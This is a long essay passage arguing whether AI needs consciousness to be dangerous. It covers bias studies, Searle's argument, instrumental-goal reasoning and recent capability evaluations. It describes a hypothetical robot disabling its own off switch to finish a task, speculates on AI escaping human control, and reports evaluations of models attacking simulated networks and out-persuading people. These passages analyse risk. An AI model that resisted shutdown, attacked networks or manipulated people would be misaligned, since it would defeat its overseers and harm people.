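Art is a good test of human pride because many people regard creativity as uniquely human. In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues (2023) report four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that devaluing AI art helps people protect that belief.

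Other researchers have since found the bias in writing, though the evidence was mixed at first. In 2023, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that telling readers that AI wrote a short story had no meaningful effect on how they rated it. The researchers changed their conclusion after more experiments. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing* gives the average penalty as 6.2 percent and reports that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it, including making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration.

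A 6.2 percent penalty is small, and some of the individual experiments found no clear effect on readers' ratings of creativity or quality. Pride may not be the main cause of the penalty. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes two experiments in which readers thought less effort had gone into the AI's writing. When the researchers adjusted for this, the penalty disappeared, and the AI label even seemed to help. Readers may have valued the effort they thought went into the writing.

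Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found the bias in judgments of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Judges then chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | 556 people | 13 AI models |
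|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Wounded human pride doesn't easily explain the models' bias. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned it in training from human writing and preferences. People might likewise learn the bias from their culture without feeling threatened, although the culture's bias could still come from pride.

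Outside the laboratory, art often comes without a reliable label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, then chose a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to credit a picture to a human if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how other people judged the same picture and how the same person judged the others. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favourite, and they were especially likely to think a human had made it.

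People may infer that a human made a picture because it moves them, or they may like it more because they already believe a human made it. The data are consistent with both explanations. Either way, someone who thinks machines cannot make moving art could love a machine's picture and count it as another example of moving art made by a human.

This bias is far from enough to explain the spark objection, however. People who pay more for a handmade chair do not usually doubt that a factory can make chairs. Similarly, someone can value a poem because a person wrote it and still accept that a machine could have written the same words.

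### Intuitions about minds and matter

People may also doubt that machines can think because they intuitively separate mind from matter. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that this dualism comes naturally to children. In an experiment from the same year, Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund had children watch a puppet show in which an alligator eats a mouse. The children were more likely to say that the dead mouse still had thoughts and emotions than that it still had bodily needs. People who feel that a mind could outlast its body may doubt that assembling the right physical parts is enough to create one.

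Clark Barrett and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in six populations, including several outside the West, but most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers, and people in all six populations usually said that mental states end at death. So dualism may be an easy way to think without being everyone's default.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* provides the most relevant evidence about machines. In its experiments, 3,455 people imagined future AI systems that were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant. The ratings rose when the researchers described the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain. A strict dualist has no obvious reason to think that copying the brain would make a machine more conscious, so many participants probably thought the brain mattered. Their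 low ratings may reflect a rough version of biological naturalism more than a belief in souls.

Ali Ladak and colleagues study a related attitude called *substratism*, which is giving AI less moral concern because it is made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. Their work, listed in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), includes five studies with 2,129 participants. They argue that this bias may explain why people grant AI systems little moral concern even when told the systems are indistinguishable from humans. But denying a machine consciousness or moral concern is different from denying that it could do a job, so these studies are more relevant to premise 2 than to 3a.

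### What we know about researchers

None of these experiments was designed to test AI researchers, and people who build AI systems may react differently from the public. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which covered both AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10 percent for the median researcher. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any of the tasks listed.

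Researchers therefore seem less likely than the public to accept premise 3a when X is consciousness. This may be because they know more about how machines perform such tasks, or because people who think machines can never think tend to choose other careers. The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show what caused them.

Turing's guess about intellectuals does not have much support either. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) found that interviewees at higher-ranked universities were somewhat *more* likely to believe that AGI will happen. The correlation was about 0.27 among 71 people, and Gates did not correct for the many comparisons. University rank is also a poor measure of how much someone's pride depends on thinking. A better test would repeat Santoro and Monin's experiment with AI researchers, then ask them about premises 2 and 3.

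One reason may be that most of the researchers Gates interviewed had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years. Gates points out that they have little incentive to. A researcher's next paper or promotion depends on results this year. Many of their answers about AGI were therefore probably improvised, which would fit the cases where someone first said "never" and later gave a date.

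Many researchers were also tired of fears inspired by films, which they often met in public discussion of AI. They told Gates that this was "not a Terminator situation", and they were right that their systems did not resemble a robot that hates people. But someone who often has to give this answer may start using it for every warning about AI, including those that do not involve hatred or any other human feeling. "It's only a machine" ends the conversation quickly, and a listener could easily take it for a considered view about the limits of machines.

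### Seeing a mind in fluent text

Other biases make people too ready to believe that machines think. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, the chatbot that some judges still mistook for a person in the recent Turing tests. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding key words in what someone typed and turning the sentence into a question. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether they had come because they were unhappy.

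Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read a mind into a computer's words is now called the ELIZA effect. The tendency is understandable, since until recently almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

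Today's chatbots are far more fluent. *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023) reports that people attributed more of a mind to ChatGPT after a short encounter with it. Experts can also see minds in chatbots. *Behaviourism's revenge* describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly in 2022 that one of the company's language models showed signs of consciousness, and even sought legal representation for it.

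People can be sceptical of machine minds in general and still respond to a particular chatbot as if it had a mind. The participants who rated an imaginary AI about as conscious as an ant gave higher ratings when they formed an emotional connection with it during the interaction.

Researchers who know about the ELIZA effect have good reason to distrust their impressions of a fluent system, but they can overcorrect and dismiss everything it does as a trick. By checking the system's work, they can avoid both trusting it too readily and dismissing it unfairly.

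### Who gains from each prediction

AI companies have a financial reason to predict AGI. Investors will pay for more computers if they expect the resulting AI to do most human work, and employees who own shares benefit too. Some critics of the companies have a similar incentive. An organisation that works on the dangers of AGI will raise money more easily if donors think AGI is close, and an author who predicts catastrophe may sell more books than one who predicts gradual change.

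Sceptics can also gain from their position. A researcher whose own approach has lost funding to language models has a professional interest in seeing those models fail, and a well-known critic may have a lot to lose by changing sides. A company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer people to see its products as ordinary tools. Researchers who think AGI is impossible also don't have to ask whether their own work is bringing something dangerous closer.

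Money can influence what counts as AGI. Bergen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders often judge AGI by profitability instead of intelligence. In 2024 The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies had opposite financial interests in whether a system counted as AGI.

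It is unclear how much these incentives influence researchers' predictions. When an audience member asked about the rewards for optimism, Gates said the study had not adjusted for them, but that the number of people who thought AGI would never happen had been a surprise. In the follow-up analysis, industry researchers tended to predict AGI only slightly earlier than academics did. If salaries largely determined predictions, we might expect a bigger difference. But the groups were small, and many academics receive industry funding or hope for an industry job, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

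## Must an AI system have the spark to be dangerous?

Belief in a human spark is reassuring only if a machine without one would be harmless (premise 3b). Searle offered the best-known defence of this premise in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014.

### Searle's case for not worrying

One of the books under review was *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, warned that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle replied that a computer cannot turn on us because it cannot want anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

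1. Some things exist whatever people think about them, such as mountains. Others, such as money, exist only because people treat them in a certain way.
2. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical changes, which count as adding because people interpret them that way.
3. The same is true of everything a computer does. People may talk as if it had beliefs, desires and motives, but it has none.
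4. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us would need a real motive, and only a conscious being can have one.
5. So no computer will set out to destroy us on its own.

Searle accepted that for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess, the right behaviour is enough and nobody need care whether the computer is conscious. He thought malice was different because it mattered that "the malicious motivation should be real". As in his 1980 paper, he made an exception for an artificial brain that duplicated the real brain's causal powers, the way an artificial heart duplicates a real heart's power to pump blood.

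The argument is most persuasive about persistence. A burglar who finds the front door locked will try a window, but a falling branch that misses the roof poses no further threat. If computers are like branches, they may cause accidents but will not work against us, so careful engineering and an off switch should be enough to keep us safe.

Jaeger and other defenders of the organism-based view give a second argument for the same conclusion. They hold that only a being that must keep itself alive has goals of its own. On this view, a computer has nothing at stake, even when someone is about to turn it off, so it is hard to see why it would resist.

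### Harm that people intend

Searle thought that machines without minds could still do harm. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle's view that computers have no will and so are dangerous only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

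Misuse is a large exception. If a criminal gang uses an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, the system needs only the skill to do it, because the gang already has the motive. A more skilful system makes the gang more dangerous, whether or not the system feels anything. Premise 3b is therefore false if "dangerous" includes misuse, and its defenders have to limit it to harm that no person intends. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, by the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025), makes the same distinction, because the danger in misuse comes mostly from the user.

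Floridi, who wrote the other book that Searle reviewed, shows that premise 2 gives little reassurance by itself. In his reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books, he agreed that digital systems cannot think or know. He called them "no cleverer than a toaster", but said that they outperform people at more and more tasks. He thought the pressing problem was what these systems could achieve as people's surroundings increasingly suited them. In the title of *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts the objection's conclusion about AGI but rejects its conclusion about danger.

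### Harm that nobody intends

Levine's comparison with fire and nuclear reactions also suggests a problem for the limited version of 3b, because something without a will can still cause a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor had no will, and nobody wanted it to explode in 1986. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) says that Searle has it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google did not have to decide whether its self-driving cars had minds before working to make them safe.

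The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives an example from finance. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automatic trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Like the falling branch described above, the code had no malice and did not try to stop anyone from correcting it. The example shows that software can do harm without a motive, but it does not show whether software could be persistent.

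Deep Blue is a better example of persistence. Searle denied that it literally played chess against Kasparov, since it was not conscious. But when Kasparov blocked one line of attack, Deep Blue looked for another by working through possible moves, scoring the resulting positions and choosing the move with the best prospects. Kasparov chose his moves differently, but on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the difference as unimportant. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush them. Readers in that position would care about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how effectively it does so, whether or not it counts as a chess player.

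Searle could answer that Deep Blue only behaves *as if* it wanted to win. That may be true, but being crushed by such a system is no better than being crushed by one that really wants to win. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) similarly objects that Searle is arguing about what to call the machine's activity. Even on his own account, the electrical changes in a computer are as real as mountains, and they can start motors and send messages. If "set out to destroy us" means acting from a felt motive, step 5 may be correct, but we can't infer from it what computers will do. If the phrase describes a pattern of behaviour, step 4 is false. The argument seems reassuring only because it shifts between these two meanings, as the argument about chief executives did with "creative".

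His comparison with the artificial heart has the same weakness. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an artificial heart does not skip a beat in terror or wonder. It copies only the heart's pumping, which is enough for a patient who needs blood pumped. Similarly, to make effective plans, a machine would need to copy whatever makes a person's plans effective. Whether that includes consciousness is an open question, which Searle's argument about motives does not answer.

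VanRullen quotes a thought experiment from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. You then learn that the program will be conscious when it runs. Russell says this should make no difference to your prediction, and he is right if your analysis was complete. In practice nobody can analyse a large neural network that thoroughly, so learning that it was conscious might be useful evidence about what it could do or how it would treat people, though any damage would still come from its behaviour.

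### How training can produce a goal

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas engineers train today's systems. A simplified version of one standard training method, *reinforcement learning*, shows how training can produce goal-directed behaviour. Suppose engineers want a robot to deliver parcels in office buildings.

1. They start with a neural network whose settings, θ, are random numbers. In any situation s, the network gives each possible action a, such as turning left, a probability π(a | s).
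2. The network controls the robot for one attempt, and picks actions according to these probabilities.
3. A separate program gives the attempt a score R, which is 1 if the parcel reaches the right door and 0 if it does not.
4. The training procedure adjusts the settings after each action in the attempt:

   new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the settings to make that action more probable, and α is a small number that limits the size of the change. Only a successful attempt changes the settings, making its actions more likely next time.
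5. The engineers repeat this over millions of attempts, with different buildings and obstacles. A network that has memorised one route will usually fail, so training tends to produce a network that keeps track of the door and finds a way around obstacles.

If someone now blocks a corridor, the robot takes another. It is as persistent as the burglar, and nobody had to give it feelings at any step. The "reward" is a number in a calculation that works the same way whether or not the network enjoys anything. This shows that engineers can produce persistent behaviour without knowing how to produce experiences or checking for them, though it does not prove that the trained network has none.

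Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. This complicates the organism-based argument, which says that a machine's goals come from people. People chose the score here, but the program's goal depended on which behavior happened to earn that score in training.

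Language models first learn to predict text. Much of that text describes people pursuing goals, so a model can learn to continue a plan as a person would. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to make the models better at tasks such as fixing software. Either stage could make a model persist at a task, but it may still have no goal that lasts beyond that task.

Yudkowsky and Soares use sneezing to distinguish an action from the feeling that goes with it. They write on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a body without a brain could make all the motions of a sneeze if someone sent the right signals to its nerves. They think a machine could likewise investigate whatever it failed to predict without feeling curious. Sneezing is a reflex, however, and flexible thought may be harder to separate from feeling.

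Some of their other examples are weaker than they look. Slime moulds can solve mazes, but they are alive, so Jaeger could say that they have goals of their own. Stock markets predict how companies will do, but they depend on the judgement of conscious traders. Evolution is a better example because it produced eyes and wings without experience or intention, though it could not plan ahead.

### Why almost any goal could cause trouble

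The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that a machine might be very intelligent but asks why it would want to overthrow anyone. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of a particular kind of primate. Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not come with any particular final goal. He worries about instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which would help with almost any final goal.

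Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, and "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and that otherwise it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Its chance of bringing the coffee is:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch first, which would take time and cut its success rate to 93 percent. Since 0.93 is more than 0.855, a robot that always chooses the plan most likely to deliver coffee will disable the switch, without fearing death or resenting its owner. Even if a machine has nothing at stake when someone unplugs it, as some claim, this robot has a reason to prevent it, because being unplugged makes it less likely to deliver the coffee.

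The same reasoning applies to resources. Imagine a system that divides 100 units of water between a factory, f, and a river, r, with instructions only to make the factory produce as much as possible. If every extra unit increases production, the best plan is:

f = 100, r = 0

The river dries up because the instructions didn't mention it. In a reply that MIRI reproduces, Russell makes the general point that if a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those. An instruction to leave 40 units in the river would fix this case, but the system's designers would also have to think of everything else that mattered.

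MIRI compares such a system to an invasive species, which can drive local animals to extinction without hating them, by being better at getting food. The comparison is a useful reply to people who think only malice is dangerous, but invasive species evolved to survive and spread, whereas engineers can choose what to reward in a machine.

How much trouble instrumental goals would cause depends on the machine. The coffee robot would protect its switch only if it knew about the switch, understood that pressing it would stop the delivery, and could do something about it. If its designers count disabling the switch as a failure, the robot gains nothing from that plan, but the designers would then have to consider other plans, such as hiding from the owner. Both examples also assume a system that always chooses the highest-scoring plan, while a real trained network may follow habits that its designers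 find acceptable. The argument shows that self-preservation and competition for resources do not require feelings, but people have to test a particular system to find out how strongly it would show these behaviors.

### Would a more intelligent machine choose better goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a more serious difficulty for this kind of warning. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

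1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. A machine with general intelligence could presumably do what people do and reflect on whether its goal is a good one. If a person somehow grew up wanting only to make paperclips, they could think about it and stop.

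A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never become a threat. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, so it cannot work out that someone might unplug it. Müller and Cannon compare such a machine to a foot soldier who finds good ways of carrying out orders. A general also has to decide what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous machine would have to think like the general, and that a machine that can do this should be able to question its goals.

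Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but would never conclude "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They say the line between these thoughts seems arbitrary. Cannon also put the argument to the people it criticises, in the LessWrong post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, hoping that they would catch any mistakes.

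The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would use that same goal to judge the alternatives. Suppose a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal while it is deciding, so it will pick the option that leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be to keep the goal it has.

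This is a reason to draw the line where it is. "I cannot win if I am turned off" is a fact about cause and effect, and a good planner needs many such facts. "Some things are more important than winning" is true only by some standard of importance, and a machine that cares only about winning has no standard that would make it true. Häggström says such a machine could consider the thought and reject it. More intelligence can make a false belief harder to reach, as it does with the belief that the moon is made of green cheese.

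Müller and Cannon make their case look stronger by including facts among the thoughts they say the machine can't have. One such fact is that dominating the world would involve suppressing others, which might cause suffering. A machine with that plan would need to know this to predict who would resist. It could know this without caring, just as a con artist may know exactly how much a victim will suffer.

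Häggström does describe a case where the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in sight unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in a heap the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine agrees because that leads to more paperclips. It has changed its goal for the sake of the old one, so this is not the kind of moral insight Müller and Cannon have in mind.

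They can still point out that people do revise their deepest goals. Häggström suggests that this is partly because people don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. But the same may be true of trained AI systems. The paperclip maximiser has one clear, stable goal by definition, but training may produce a mixture of conflicting tendencies. Reflection could change such a system for better or worse. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence *can* go with terrible goals, so we can't infer from it how often training will produce them.

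Häggström also admits that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths. The machine would be sure to improve its goals only if three things held:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants.
- Any sufficiently intelligent being can find out which ones.
- Any such being that finds out will act accordingly.

Philosophers dispute all three, and he calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If m is the probability that it holds, and r is the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't, the overall risk is at least:

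(1 − m) × r

Someone who gives the Tall Order an even chance should therefore cut their estimate of the risk by no more than half, and perhaps by less, because true morality might not favour us. Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure matters, in which case a moral superintelligence would have reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds, and he estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10 percent.

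This dispute is awkward for anyone who holds premise 3b. Müller and Cannon argue that the full human ability to reflect would make a machine *safer*, so a capable machine without it should worry us more. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### How consciousness could matter indirectly

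VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and expects the risk to depend on intelligence. He imagines something like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio* making an existing AI system conscious without changing its abilities. The system would be no better at harming people than before. However, he describes ways consciousness could change the risk indirectly.

Consciousness might reduce the risk, because a conscious machine might feel empathy and so avoid hurting people even where its training had not taught it to. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano goes further and calls computers without consciousness "sociopaths". If he is right, a machine without the spark is more dangerous than one with it, the opposite of what 3b claims. VanRullen says only that this is conceivable. He mentions the objection that humans are conscious, and presumably capable of empathy, yet have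 created most of the threats to their own existence, including nuclear weapons.

Consciousness might also increase the risk if some advanced abilities depend on it. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", by analogy with tasks that quantum computers can do far more easily than ordinary ones. If such abilities exist, developers who wanted them would build conscious machines, on purpose or by accident.

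This is also the most promising way to defend 3b. VanRullen assumes that a computer could be conscious, but a biological naturalist such as Seth could deny that and accept the rest of his argument. If the most dangerous abilities require consciousness and no digital computer can be conscious, no digital computer will have those abilities. The argument is valid, but its defenders have to say which abilities require consciousness. VanRullen's candidates include forming concepts, reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking. Language models can already do some of this, as the experiments with "spider" and "ant" showed, so a defender would have to name a more demanding ability.

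VanRullen adds that a conscious AI might turn against people because they had mistreated it. A chatbot that feels nothing could also be dangerous if someone believes it has feelings, because they might hurt themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests.

### What each kind of harm would require

Whether a machine needs the spark to be dangerous depends on the harm. An attack on a computer network works if the commands exploit a real flaw, and persuasion works if the words change someone's mind. Carrying out a long plan is harder, because a system has to keep track of its aim and deal with surprises for days or months. Humans would permanently lose control of AI systems if they could no longer correct or stop them and could not regain the ability to do so. That might happen because a system outwitted them, or because they gradually handed over decisions they could not take back.

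In the table below, "needed" means that a system without X could not cause the harm or have the ability. This is reassuring only if machines cannot have X, and machines have already produced new and useful ideas.

| Candidate for X | Network attack | Persuasion | Long planning | Lasting loss of human control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soul | Not needed | Not needed | Disputed | Disputed | Commands and words can have their effect whatever produced them, but some religious philosophers think that real reasoning requires an immaterial mind |
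| Phenomenal consciousness | Not needed | Not needed | Disputed | Disputed | People seem to need conscious access to combine ideas over time, but nobody has shown that the feeling does the work |
| Understanding in Searle's sense | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Searle grants that a system without it could give equally good answers, and a plan contained in those answers would work equally well |
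| Creativity, as new and useful ideas | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Disputed | Known flaws and familiar appeals often work, but long plans meet unforeseen obstacles; people could also give up control without a machine outwitting them |
| Goals that come from staying alive | Not needed | Not needed | Disputed | Disputed | A user or a training process can supply a goal, but Jaeger doubts that a system with nothing at stake can tell what matters in a new situation |
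| Mathematical insight beyond any program | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | None of these requires a system to recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true |

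## What harm have AI systems shown they can do?

Researchers have tested AI systems on three of the harms in that table: network attack, persuasion and long-term planning. Nobody has shown that these systems are conscious, understand anything in Searle's sense or have goals that come from needing to stay alive. If a harm requires one of these properties and machines lack it, the systems should fail the tests for that harm.

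### Attacking a network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that control industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished The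 Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time could easily score 3 in one set of ten and 6 in the next, so those two scores alone don't show that the newer version is better. But this uncertainty hardly matters for premise 3b, because if a machine without X completes the attack even once, the attack does not require X.

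The simulations were easier than many real attacks. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

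### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a typed conversation with an AI or a human, without saying which, and asked them to rate the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

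| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

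All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, were paid for an average of eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, the researchers found no one in any group they analysed who was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

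Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached champion debaters, though that still makes it a very good persuader. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The AI may therefore have won mostly by saying more, without any special insight into people.

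Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group's, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with professional canvassers. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, though this reflects their impressions and isn't evidence that the model felt empathy.

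The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they could not detect any effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be much harder to out-persuade. The study shows that a machine can out-persuade experts in a short typed conversation, which would be useful to a swindler, but it doesn't show that a machine can change a whole population's opinions for long.

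### Completing long tasks

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *50 percent time horizon*. Skilled people first do the tasks, and the time they take counts as the length of each task. The researchers then fit a curve to an AI system's successes and failures:

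P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. In 2025 the researchers estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

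By May 2026 the best models were reaching the limits of the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the horizon of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, so there are few that a very capable model might fail. Mythos Preview does well on long software tasks, but we don't know how much longer a task it could handle.

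A 16-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster, so the figure does not mean that a model works alone for 16 hours. A model with this horizon also cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person two days, because the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60 percent cut.

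Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes, so a robot run by that model would have had trouble with the coffee task in Russell's off-switch example.

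These results still bear on whether long planning requires consciousness. METR's example of a task that takes hours is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An AI that succeeds at such work has to keep track of its goal and change its approach. If the models are unconscious, this much planning does not require consciousness, though a plan that lasts for months and has to survive human opposition might.

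### Helping novices in a laboratory

The coffee result suggests that physical work may be a weak point, and a biology trial gives this some support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

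Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. Of the people who had AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though that difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

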